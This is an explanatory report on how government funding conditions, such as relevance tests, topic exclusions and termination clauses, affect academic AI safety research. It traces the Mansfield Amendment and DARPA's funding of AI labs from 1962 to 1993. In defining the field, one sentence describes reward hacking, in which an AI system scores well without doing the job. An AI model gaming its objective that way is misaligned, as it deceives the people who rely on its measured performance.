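# How government funding conditions shape academic AI safety research

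## How governments pay for university research, and what they can ask in return

Academic research on AI safety, like most university science, depends on money from outside the university. Governments supply part of that money and attach conditions to it. A funding condition is anything a researcher or university must do, avoid or accept to get or keep research money. It can be as small as an annual progress report or as large as a change in whom the university admits. The worry for AI safety is that a condition may steer researchers away from questions about AI systems that need asking, or discourage them from publishing the answers.

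Before the Second World War, American universities got their research money mainly from donors and private foundations, according to the historian Alma Steingart in *A Brief History of Science Funding* (Hond, 2025). During the war, a federal office paid for research with military uses. Its head, Vannevar Bush, then persuaded the federal government to keep funding research in peacetime and to support basic research, which has no particular application in view. The National Science Foundation (NSF) followed in 1950. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the NSF's budget rose from $40 million to $134 million within a year. As the sums grew, members of Congress began to ask what taxpayers were getting for their money, and officials have set most funding conditions since then in response to that question.

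### Types of award, and who chooses

A U.S. federal agency has three main ways to pay a university for research. It signs a contract when it is buying something for its own use, such as a study it has specified. It makes a grant when it wants to support work that serves a public purpose and does not expect to take much part in it. If it expects "substantial involvement", the U.S. Code (2021) requires it to use a cooperative agreement, which lets agency staff help steer the project.

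For academics, the practical difference between a grant and a contract is who has the idea for the research. Under a grant, the principal investigator (the academic who leads the project) conceives the scope and has some room to change it, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Federal Funding (Grants vs Cooperative Agreements vs Contracts)*, a chart for its staff. A contract falls under the government's purchasing rules. Grantees, like vendors, enter a binding relationship with the government and have to meet its conditions, according to OSTI's *Grants/Contracts Differences*, a guide from the US Department of Energy.

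Who picks the projects probably matters more than the type of award. In peer review, other researchers in the field judge the proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), the agency generally selects the reviewers, who may come from outside it. The alternative is a programme manager, an agency official who chooses projects and sets their goals, often without a panel of peers. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-shot technology, is the best-known example. A panel draws on the judgement of several people who know the subject, but it is slow and may favour what the field already believes. A programme manager can back an idea that most of the field thinks is silly, but can also ignore a good idea for years, and the applicant has nobody else to ask.

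Foundations tend to work in the second way. Coefficient Giving, the largest foundation funder of AI safety, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that its staff approved a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

Since August 2025, political appointees have also had to review discretionary grants before agencies issue them, under Executive Order 14332, published in the Federal Register as *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025). Peer reviewers may still advise, and before 2025 they generally did no more than that, but appointees may no longer "ministerially ratify or routinely defer" to their advice. The director of the American Educational Research Association (AERA) called this "an unprecedented attack on scientific peer review", as quoted in AERA's *Executive Order Targets Federal Grantmaking, Expands Political Oversight and Termination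 Authority* (2025).

### Conditions, from one project to the whole university

Conditions come from several levels of law, and the level determines who can change them. The Congressional Research Service ranks the statute that sets up a grant programme first, then federal regulations, then agency guidance and the terms of the individual award. Only Congress can remove a condition written into a statute, but an agency can add one to the terms of its next grant.

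The condition with the shortest reach is the relevance test, which requires a project to serve a stated purpose of the funder. The classic case is the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which required research funded by the Defense Department to have a military purpose. Executive Order 14332 contains a looser test, under which awards must, "where applicable", "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". How much such a test constrains research depends on who decides what is relevant and how far researchers can pass it by relabelling, which means describing unchanged work in the funder's preferred words.

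Topic priorities draw researchers to a subject by setting money aside for it, which leaves everyone else to compete for the rest. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the US government made this pledge in July 2026, while its senior science adviser said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Chemists can still work without AI, but the money gives them a reason to use it.

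Funders can also exclude topics. The 2025 order bars the use of awards to promote, among other things, racial preferences, illegal immigration, and the idea that sex is a matter of choice, or to support any initiative that would "promote anti-American values". The last item is so vague that applicants cannot know in advance what it covers. The order could also affect AI research, since its opening section lists NSF money for "AI-powered social media censorship tools" among the abuses it cites as its justification.

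Other rules determine who may join the team, whether a foreign colleague may see the data, or whether the sponsor reads the paper before it goes to a journal. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, proposed new rules for nearly all federal grants. They include limits on using grant money for publication fees and international collaboration, according to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026).

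A termination right lets the funder stop paying partway through a project. Current government-wide rules let an agency, where the law permits, end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The second Trump administration has terminated billions of dollars' worth of awards, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it has often relied on such clauses. OMB's proposal would also allow termination whenever the agency decides that this is in its own interest, so an official would no longer have to reach some judgement about the project. This is termination for convenience, which government buyers have long had in contracts, and it requires no fault by the researcher. Congress has barred OMB from finalising the rule through 11 December 2026, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from a biologists'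 association that opposes the rule. In November the NSF dropped its plan to align its own terms with the proposal, van Deelen reports.

Some conditions bind the whole university, including people who never applied for the grant. In spring 2025 the administration announced it was terminating $400 million in grants to Columbia University over alleged breaches of antidiscrimination law. Most of the money came from the National Institutes of Health, and Columbia settled in July to get its funding restored. Steingart, who teaches there, told Hond that using research money as leverage for concessions was a break with the past. The administration put similar demands in writing in October 2025, when it sent nine universities the Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education to sign. Such conditions may have no connection with the research, so a laboratory can lose its money over a dispute about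 campus discipline.

### Fundamental research and Directive 189

The US government has limited, at least on paper, its own power to restrict the publication of university research. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting useful technology from American campuses. In 1982, the Defense Department and the NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of the problem, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The study found that a good deal of technology had leaked by many routes, but that universities and open publication had contributed little.

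President Reagan's administration responded with National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It applies to "fundamental research", which it defines as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes proprietary research, as well as industrial development, design and production. Under the policy, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the research, and it must consider whether to do so before making the award. It may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

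That exception is substantial because it covers restrictions set by statute, such as export controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1980s article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned relieved academics that a closer reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole. The directive is also only presidential policy, so a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

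Universities still organise their rules around Directive 189. Under Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021), a project that accepts limits on publication or on foreign staff no longer counts as fundamental research. This makes the protection somewhat circular, since it covers only research whose results circulate freely. A sponsor who insists on a veto over papers moves the project out of the protected category, and the university's real defence is to refuse the money. The directive deals only with secrecy and not with other kinds of condition, so it does not protect a researcher whose proposal an agency rejects or whose grant it ends.

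### AI safety research and who pays for it

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems. It includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and interpretability research, which studies why a system behaves as it does, including what happens inside it. It also includes research on adversarial robustness, which is whether a system keeps working as intended when someone tries to make it fail, and evaluation, which tests what systems can and will do. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the technical agenda to the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The problems it describes include reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the job, and scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot easily check.

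Roytburg and Miller distinguish AI safety research from AI ethics, which deals with fairness, accountability and present social harms. The boundary is blurred, but funding conditions can make it matter which side a project falls on. A study of racial bias in a model and a study of its robustness may use much the same methods, but the exclusions in the 2025 order seem to make the first a riskier grant proposal.

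AI safety is a small part of AI research. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out those on safety or ethics. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, under 3 per cent, and another 609 as mixed. The count leaves out preprints, where much safety work first appears, and does not separate university authors from company ones, so it does not measure how much of the work is academic. Academics train most of the people whom companies and institutes later hire, develop mathematics and theory not yet used in products, and can publish a finding about a company's model without that company's permission. They usually lack the computing power and the access to unreleased models that company researchers have.

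No reliable total exists for what the world spends on AI safety research. Foundations publish the best figures. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists eleven funders, and its rows add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. These totals are uncertain because some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another, and several entries are admitted guesses. The digest also lists $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, while the foundation reports $351 million.

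Universities probably receive a small part of this funding. The largest grants that Coefficient Giving describes go to independent organisations, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research. Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on academic research, made 27 grants in 2025 totalling about $10 million.

No figure even this reliable exists for companies' spending on their own safety research. Outsiders have to guess at team sizes and salaries, and the total depends on whether teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests counts as research or product work. Company and foundation money are also hard to separate. The bulletin lists the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, with an expected $250 million for 2026. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that other leading donors'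 wealth also depends heavily on AI.

Government funding figures are incomplete. In October 2026 Britain promised a further £120 million ($161 million) to its AI Security Institute, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Coefficient Giving committed more than twice that in August 2026 alone. The institute tests powerful models before their release as well as supporting research, so the £120 million is not a figure for universities either. In the United States the money is part of wider research programmes at several agencies, and any total would depend on which projects are counted as safety research.

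### What independence consists of

Research independence has four parts: researchers choose their questions, choose their methods, publish the results, and stay funded when the results are unwelcome. A funder can grant some of these and withhold others. For example, a programme manager may fix the question and the milestones but let the team publish everything. An NSF grant may leave question, method and publication to the researcher, then end in its second year because priorities have changed. The fourth part is the hardest to observe, because a researcher who expects to lose funding over an unwelcome result may never run the experiment.

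The main disagreement is over who should set the direction of research. Defenders of conditions argue that the government, in the words of the 2025 order, "holds tax revenue in trust for the American people", while peer reviewers are unelected and belong to the same profession as the applicants. The order also says that outside researchers cannot reproduce a significant proportion of federally funded results, which is a fair reason not to leave quality entirely to the field. Critics reply, as Bush did, that research tied to particular goals misses discoveries nobody thought to ask for. They add that a funder who picks the questions will tend to avoid those whose answers could embarrass it, and that a government may be promoting AI, buying it and funding research into its failures at the same time. Hardly anyone thinks a public funder should set no direction at all, so much depends on whether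 researchers can find other funding for questions the government declines. Steingart remarked to Hond that a leading AI academic who loses public funding will have plenty of companies eager to hire them, but this is less reassuring for research into whether those companies' systems are safe than for AI research in general.

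## Requiring military relevance: the Mansfield Amendment

For one fiscal year, Congress applied a strict relevance test to all research the Defense Department funded. The test was in Section 203 of the military procurement act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which became law that November. It barred the department from using money authorised by the act for any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". On a plain reading, this excluded research that only benefited defence in general or that might lead to a military use several steps later. The clause became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

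### Mansfield's argument

Mansfield objected to universities' dependence on the military more than to any particular project. He said the Defense Department's request for fiscal 1970 would give $311 million to basic research of the kind universities traditionally do, compared with $277 million from the NSF. By those figures, military funding was 112 per cent of the NSF's. He proposed to reduce it to no more than 25 per cent by the end of fiscal 1971, according to *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* (Physics Today, February 1970). Congress and the president could make up the difference through civilian agencies or let the total fall, which in his view "would not be a national calamity".

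His adviser Charles Ferris was blunter in a 1971 interview, printed alongside Physics Today's *Paxton to head new NSF Division of Materials Research*. He said scientists had exposed themselves to the charge of prostitution by taking defence money while claiming that their work had nothing to do with defence. He added that Congress had looked too immature to support basic research for its own sake. Physics Today (1986) described the amendment as a riposte to campus demonstrations against the Vietnam War, but neither man gave that as a reason in the magazine's reports from the time.

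John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, disputed both Mansfield's total and his remedy. He replied that the total included a good deal of applied research, much of it classified. The Department of Defense's *The University Role in Defense Research and Development* (1987) gives him some support. It lists $127 million for the department's basic research at universities in fiscal 1970 and $216 million for all its university research and development. Its categories may not match Mansfield's, and its figures are sums committed after budget cuts.

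Foster also argued that the department needed its own contact with scientists. To choose research for the military, he said, NSF staff would have to attend the services' briefings and visit their laboratories, or the NSF would be "an unnecessary and ineffective middleman". Ferris answered that "$300 million per year is a hell of a big communication link". Foster had a good case for funding basic research close to military problems, but it did not apply to the tooth decay research that the Navy had supported since the 1950s.

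### How the department applied the test

At first, Foster's office wrote that the Pentagon already supported only relevant research and foresaw no new type of review. After this angered Mansfield, David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, promised to comply. He asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider examining the marginal projects, but the Academy did not want to judge work by its military relevance rather than its scientific merit, so the services had to examine the projects themselves.

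On 2 December 1969 Packard ordered project managers to write a plain statement of each project's work, purpose and military function. The services were to end any project that failed this test. Later that month Foster sent them an outline of the steps, in which he acknowledged that nobody had yet set clear criteria. The fullest record of what followed is *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (B-167034), a report that the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, sent to Mansfield in June 1970. An official in Foster's office told the auditors that there should be no specific criteria, because relevance was a matter of individual judgement.

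Each service therefore worked out its own procedure. The Army's research office in Durham, North Carolina, which funded university work in mathematics and the physical sciences, took "apparent" to mean that someone could explain a project's military connection to a layman. It found that 78 of its 487 projects failed this test. Army headquarters thought this too strict and reinstated 14 of the 28 failed projects that involved current funding.

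In the Navy, six officials judged each project in turn, and each could overrule the ones before. Their instructions included a category for projects that failed as written but "could be revised to meet the requirement". The scientific officers closest to the general physics programme rejected 5 of 200 projects, and the final number of rejections was 47. The Air Force began with panels on which any member could reject a project. Later reviewers raised the number of rejections from 82 to 202, but the official in charge of laboratories then reversed about 42 per cent of them. Most of his reversals were in astronomy, where he thought the reviewers had known too little to see the field's uses.

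GAO reported these totals:

| Agency | Projects reviewed | Projects dropped | Fiscal 1970 money in dropped projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 (4.1%) | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 (8.8%) | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 (8.0%) | $3.9 million |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | 403 | 0 | None |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | None |
| All | About 6,600 | 434 (6.5%) | $8.8 million |

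The $8.8 million was about 2 per cent of the $379 million available for basic research that year. Three-quarters of it was for projects that had already received their money or for work in the services' own laboratories, so the services cancelled $2.2 million in planned spending. The researchers stood to lose more than that, because the services paid for most projects in instalments over many years. The 72 Air Force projects that accounted for the $3.9 million had received nearly $19 million in earlier years, and GAO thought many of them would probably have continued.

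Reviewers who dropped a project usually said either that the problem was not specific to the military and belonged to a civilian agency, or that the research was too far from any use. The Navy ended its 14-year study of diet and tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. The Air Force gave up a study of the whistling swans of Chesapeake Bay, which it had funded to prevent collisions with aircraft. The auditors mention one such collision, with a civilian plane in 1962. The Air Force also dropped 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects. The Army stopped paying for work on Riemann surfaces, a topic in pure mathematics, after 16 years. Five Army laboratories had endorsed that project at the start, though they commented that it had no direct application to their needs.

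ARPA, as DARPA was then called, was already a leading sponsor of AI laboratories, and it passed all its projects as militarily relevant. Its director told Congress that the agency had reviewed them all in 1967 and 1968 and pushed them towards defence. GAO was not convinced. One project, costing nearly $9.6 million, was to build computer tools for behavioural scientists, which seemed to the auditors a better fit for the NSF. ARPA suggested in its relevance statement that the tools might help explain why a few fighter pilots in Korea had shot down so many enemy aircraft. Officials from the military services told GAO that nearly any project could pass "by use of the proper phrases".

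The services also applied the relevance test to projects that the law did not cover. Section 203 governed only money authorised for fiscal 1970, yet 214 of the 434 dropped projects involved no such money. In Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* in July 1970, Grant Hansen, an Air Force assistant secretary, defended this by saying the Air Force was responding to what Congress intended "rather than just the specific letter of the law". If a project paid for from an earlier year's budget would clearly fail the test, the Air Force would consider moving the project's money to something more relevant.

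Hansen added that the research budget was falling anyway, by far more than the value of the doubtful projects, and that the Air Force had used Section 203 mainly to decide where to make cuts. The department as a whole had to cut basic and applied research by 13 to 15 per cent that year. Many projects would have been at risk without the amendment, so it is hard to say which ones ended because of it.

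### The softer test, and what the NSF took over

The strict wording lasted only one year. In April 1970 the House Armed Services Committee called the clause "fraught with danger" for research on which national security would depend five to ten years later, and in May the House voted to drop it. The committee did not object to funding conditions in general, and was also considering whether to deny defence research money to universities that tolerated disruptive protests.

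The Senate kept the clause, and the two chambers compromised. Under the new wording, a project needed only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", and the Secretary of Defense decided whether it had one, as Physics Today's *Prospects for physics support continue to deteriorate* reported in January 1971. Mansfield said this was worse than having no clause, because Congress had abdicated its duty to set policy. He had a point, since the Defense Department could set and apply the test itself, so the clause barely constrained it.

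The compromise was weaker than Section 203 but reached further, because it covered money from "this or any other Act". U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970) used the same phrase to limit the research that defence contractors could do on their own initiative and charge to the government. The act also barred research grants to colleges whose policy kept military recruiters off campus. In 1988 Congress added the "potential relationship" requirement to the U.S. Code (2011).

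Physics Today reported in April 1970 that Congress had set out no procedure for transferring the dropped projects to civilian agencies, and that the NSF did not yet know how many it would have to consider. Its director, William McElroy, had asked for $10 million to cover new proposals in fiscal 1971. The NSF had some experience with such transfers. The Defense Department had decided to leave high-energy physics four or five years before Section 203, and by 1969 the NSF had taken over most of a $6 million to $7 million Navy programme, according to an earlier report in Physics Today.

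By spring 1971 the sums were much larger. Agencies other than the NSF were dropping projects worth $80 million to $90 million, according to Physics Today's *Budget outlook bright or dim, depending on your viewpoint*. In response, the NSF set aside $40 million in its fiscal 1972 budget request. It asked for another $12.8 million for twelve interdisciplinary laboratories, mostly in materials science, that ARPA was giving up, and $1.8 million for the National Magnet Laboratory at MIT, which was losing its Air Force support. The total was about $55 million, or 60 to 70 per cent of what the other agencies were dropping. Section 203 accounts for only part of the gap, because the Atomic Energy Commission, which the clause did not cover, was cutting too.

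Ferris said that Mansfield's side had wanted only the money to move to a civilian agency. The projects would have to compete again under that agency's criteria. Physics Today reported that young theoretical physicists had special difficulty because reviewers of grant proposals often gave weight to past reputation. *William A. Bardeen* (2026), a biography of the particle physicist, describes a scramble for NSF and Atomic Energy Commission money at a time when university posts were very scarce.

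### New research or new descriptions

More than 93 per cent of the projects passed the review, and GAO found that much of the paperwork had been rewritten. Managers at the Army's Durham office decided that almost all their existing relevance statements needed clarifying, and the new ones that the auditors read generally named a broad area of military need but no specific function. Navy officers added terms such as "surveillance" and "navigation" to project titles. GAO was auditing the procedure and did not ask whether the test had changed the research itself.

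In *Department of Defense R & D in the University*, Glantz and Albers (1974), with colleagues at Stanford, examined all 111 defence contracts active there on 9 February 1971, worth $14.1 million. They compared the academics' descriptions of their work with those in Pentagon files, and the descriptions often differed about military purpose. The Army, for example, had described a study of amorphous semiconductors, which lack a regular crystal structure, as relevant to night-vision devices. The academic in charge called this a misstatement and said that "absolutely no connection can be made". The Army official who oversaw the contract stood by the description. The chief scientist of the Army's research office said that "basic research, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder".

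The Pentagon did not require academics to state the military relevance of their proposals, partly because the Secretary of Defense feared losing talented people if it did. Its own staff wrote the statements and used them to screen projects, so if this was relabelling, officials did it rather than academics. An academic could sincerely tell colleagues that the work had no military purpose, even though Congress received a document stating one.

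Glantz and Albers concluded that the amendment had not significantly changed the defence-funded work at Stanford. They found that military scientists judged each proposal's usefulness before the department agreed to pay, and that the services could be choosy because they received four to ten proposals for every one they funded. This contradicted many academics' belief that the Pentagon backed good science for its own sake and thought up a use afterwards. Most of the Stanford contracts were older than the amendment but, on this account, already met its test, and the new statements of military relevance recorded the reasons officials had had from the start.

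The military's reasons for funding research could be very different from the academic's reasons for doing it. The Navy supported Stanford's superconducting accelerator, although most of the physics had no apparent military application, because it wanted the refrigeration technology for radar and electronic warfare.

Glantz and Albers accepted that each project was objective in itself, but argued that the available money biased which projects scientists chose. Pentagon officials similarly told the Stanford group that without defence money, laser physics at Stanford would have had less support and theoretical statistics could not have developed in the areas it had. On this view, officials steered research when they chose among proposals, and a clause requiring them to write down their reasons could not add much to that influence.

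The study sampled contracts still active in February 1971, most of which had survived the review, so it could not cover work that had already ended. Stanford also had a lot of engineering research, which presumably passed the review more easily than pure mathematics or astronomy. The finding is good evidence about the work that stayed funded, but GAO's list of dropped projects is a better guide to the work that lost funding.

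### What officials dared to fund afterwards

The larger claim about the Mansfield Amendment is that it made officials cautious for years after Congress had softened it. This could plausibly have happened because an agency that turns down most of its applicants can change direction without ending any projects. GAO's figure of 434 does not include proposals that officials now rejected or that researchers never submitted. The new paperwork was also meant to last. From January 1970, ARPA required a section on military relevance in every request for a new or extended project, and from February, the Chief of Naval Research reviewed a summary of every new or renewed contract.

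There is little testimony from officials. Dorothy Gilford, who had managed research funding for the Navy, recalled in *A Conversation with Dorothy Gilford* (2007) that she decided not to recommend a project unless it had a statement of its relevance to the Navy. This is direct evidence that an official changed her behaviour, though a researcher could presumably have met the requirement with a well-written paragraph. Her interviewer connected the change with the amendment but dated it to 1968, a year before the law. Gilford linked the change to a congressman's remark that "the honeymoon with basic research is over". Either the date is wrong or the pressure began before the amendment.

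Ferris complained in 1971 that agencies outside the law's reach were using relevance to decide their budget cuts and making Mansfield the scapegoat. President Nixon's science adviser, Edward David, said that year that the Pentagon's general direction was still compatible with relevance, despite the looser wording. ARPA and the Air Force gave up the materials laboratories and the Magnet Laboratory after the strict test had lapsed. Either officials' caution or a shortage of money could explain this.

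*A Golden Age of General Relativity?* (2016), a history of the subject, attributes the end of 13 years of Air Force funding for gravitation research in 1969 to the amendment. The timing casts some doubt on this, since the law passed in late November and the Air Force was still deciding which projects to close the following spring. The evidence is firmer for the Navy's programmes in fundamental and elementary particle physics, which the Navy decided to drop in April 1970 after concluding that they were too broad to meet Section 203.

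The best evidence of lasting damage comes from an economics paper. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) reports that defence funding of university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Early-career scientists who had defence money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. Universities produced fewer PhDs, and fewer of them entered the defence industry. Some of the scientists who moved became more likely to patent, but overall the cuts seem to have reduced science-based innovation in related technologies. Gross and colleagues measure the effects of losing money and attribute the loss to political pressures in general, so their results cannot show what a relevance test does when the budget holds steady.

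The Department of Defense's yearly figures suggest that the clause itself played a small part in the decline of its university funding. Adjusted for inflation, the department's research and development money for universities peaked in fiscal 1964 and had fallen by 60 per cent by fiscal 1975. Nearly two-fifths of that drop came before fiscal 1970, the only year in which the strict test applied. In fiscal 1970, the universities' total fell by $47 million, not adjusted for inflation, which was about twenty times the $2.2 million of planned spending that the services cancelled under Section 203.

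The Defense Department's basic research funding for universities more than doubled in real terms between 1976 and 1986, although Congress had left the softer test of military relevance in place. If officials were still timid, that did not stop them from spending more on universities once they had more money. They may have avoided subjects they could not easily defend to a senator, but the evidence for that is mostly people's recollections.

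## Military money and the direction of AI research, 1962 to 1993

Histories of artificial intelligence often attribute a loss of funding in the 1970s to the Mansfield Amendment. AI is a good field for testing this claim because ARPA supplied most of the money for American AI research both before and after the amendment. From 1962, ARPA provided this money through its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which funded many kinds of computer research.

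### An office that asked few questions

AI was a small field when IPTO arrived. The Rockefeller Foundation had given $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop that launched the field, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), and the Air Force and Navy had then paid for modest projects. MIT's project began in 1957 with a spoken agreement. The head of a military-funded electronics laboratory gave two young mathematicians, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return, they supervised some of the laboratory's graduate students.

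IPTO's first director, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, argued that AI was central to ARPA's mission because the military would need it for command and control, the systems commanders use to follow events and direct their forces. He and his immediate successors funded work on theorem proving, language, pattern recognition and graphics as command-and-control research. That category was so broad that for ten to fifteen years McCarthy, Minsky and Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon could regard their laboratories' research as more or less free of immediate applications.

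*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that the office's projects were chosen by a few programme managers, who kept in close touch with researchers they knew and often decided on a proposal within weeks, sometimes days. They built up eight university "centers of excellence", at least three of which had generous contracts that came up for renewal only every three years. Most of the money went to a few places, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford.

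The largest early award was handled informally. Licklider worked on the proposal for Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, with Robert Fano, a former colleague there. He then apparently reviewed it without outside advice and sent it to ARPA's director for approval. About a third of the project's $2.3 million a year went to AI, with few specific objectives, and Licklider later returned to MIT to run the project. Roland and Shiman were surprised that there was little complaint about such arrangements, even from researchers outside the circle. Newell recalled that in the 1960s his group told ARPA its plans only in general terms, and once the money arrived, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with".

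ARPA's early funding was productive. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh credits it with fostering computer graphics, the Internet and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. In AI, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built Shakey, a robot whose development required basic research on planning and vision. Stanford's DENDRAL, which began with a NASA grant and continued with ARPA's help, could match expert chemists at predicting the structure of some organic molecules. The three main centres also trained many of the PhDs who took AI to other universities.

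Those other universities got much less. The National Research Council lists nine in a second tier, among them Columbia, Maryland and Texas. IPTO recruited most of its directors from the researchers it funded, and Roland and Shiman point out that people with a different view of the field were unlikely to be heard.

The founders of the three leading laboratories favoured symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to logical rules. The rival approach was neural networks, which learn from examples and are the ancestors of today's leading AI systems. The Navy had paid for the most important early ones, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons. IPTO let its favourite laboratories choose the questions, so it was unlikely to correct for what they overlooked. It is hard to know what IPTO passed over, though, because it held no formal competition. Even MIT's AI Laboratory depended on civilian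 money for some subjects. The NSF supported its studies of education and child development, according to the *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, while ARPA paid for most of the rest.

### Speech Understanding Research

IPTO became more formal under Lawrence Roberts, who took over in 1969. He gave AI its own budget line, divided into subprogrammes, and had to justify each to the Pentagon, the White House and Congress. Researchers began writing interim reports and looking for more tangible results to include.

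In 1971 Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research programme to build a computer system that could understand continuous speech. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it, and by Roberts's account the committee's chairman, J.R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, said it was impossible. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His own advisers, including Newell and Licklider, recommended a vocabulary of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people.

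Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to continue for five more. The main contracts went to Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies, Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) and System Development Corporation. At the end of the five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems and BBN demonstrated one. Nobody tested the system that SRI and System Development Corporation had built together.

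Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But DARPA (ARPA's name since 1972) and its contractors had not settled the details of the tests at the start, and they now disagreed about the results. Some researchers and DARPA managers decided the programme had failed, and DARPA ended it before the second five years.

Roland and Shiman report that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, cut speech research drastically because it had missed its benchmarks. Licklider thought the research had "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it", because it had not produced an impressive device to show people. Other participants blamed the use of short-term milestones in a field too young for them. Whichever explanation is right, having a numerical target did little to protect the researchers, because nobody had agreed beforehand how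 to measure success and the decision therefore depended on what the agency's managers thought of the demonstrations.

The programme's most valuable product was probably a statistical method that none of its milestones required. At Carnegie Mellon, two graduate students, James and Janet Baker, worked on a system called DRAGON that relied on statistics about which sounds and words tend to follow one another. This was well outside mainstream AI thinking at the university, where most of their colleagues were trying to give computers knowledge of grammar and context. HARPY grew out of DRAGON. The Bakers later founded a company, which in 1997 released a popular dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. DARPA could not have foreseen this in 1976. Researchers at IBM and elsewhere, some of them outside AI, also did a good deal to make the method work.

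DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. Once a year, every group tested its systems on the same material. Good techniques spread quickly between groups and then into products. The National Research Council adds that the annual contest may also have narrowed the range of methods researchers tried.

### What caused the cuts to AI

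Haigh doubts that the first "AI winter", which many accounts date from 1974 to 1980, took place. Membership of the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, much faster than that of the society as a whole. He thinks that the leading laboratories felt any slowdown most, and that their researchers were also the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches.

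The National Research Council found that DARPA funding did not fall much even at those laboratories. DARPA did cut speech research and move money out of robotics, and basic research fell from about 60 per cent of IPTO's budget at the start of the 1970s to 42 per cent in fiscal 1980. Researchers therefore lost freedom and support for particular kinds of work, more than they faced a general collapse in funding.

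Roberts gives the strongest testimony for blaming the Mansfield Amendment. In an interview quoted by Roland and Shiman, he recalled that the law forced IPTO to produce considerable paperwork and do more development work so that it could defend its mix of work. He said that in IPTO's submissions to Congress on AI, "the possible impact was emphasized, not the theoretical considerations". The amendment also encouraged members of Congress to ask why the Pentagon was paying for computers to play chess and checkers.

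MIT's proposals changed in the same direction. In *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, Minsky and Papert (1973) conceded that the laboratory's earlier proposals had not given a very clear picture of its actual projects or their practical consequences. They now listed milestones. In one, a computer with eyes and hands would take an instruction in ordinary English, find a faulty diode on a circuit board and replace it. In another, a robot would make a cup of instant coffee. Neither task had an obvious military function. Minsky and Papert would not give dates, but said they would be surprised if any milestone took as long as three years. They also wrote that their technical direction was the same as in 1970 and 1971. The change looks a lot like relabelling, though a funder could later judge the laboratory against the milestones.

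However, ARPA had approved all of its projects in the Section 203 review, and the strict wording had already lapsed when Roberts committed $15 million to speech research. Some histories misdescribe the amendment in ways that make it look more important. Roland and Shiman call it a ban on basic research by the Defense Department, but the law required only that research have a direct relationship to a military function. Haigh dates it to 1973, which fits the timing of the cuts better than the correct date of 1969.

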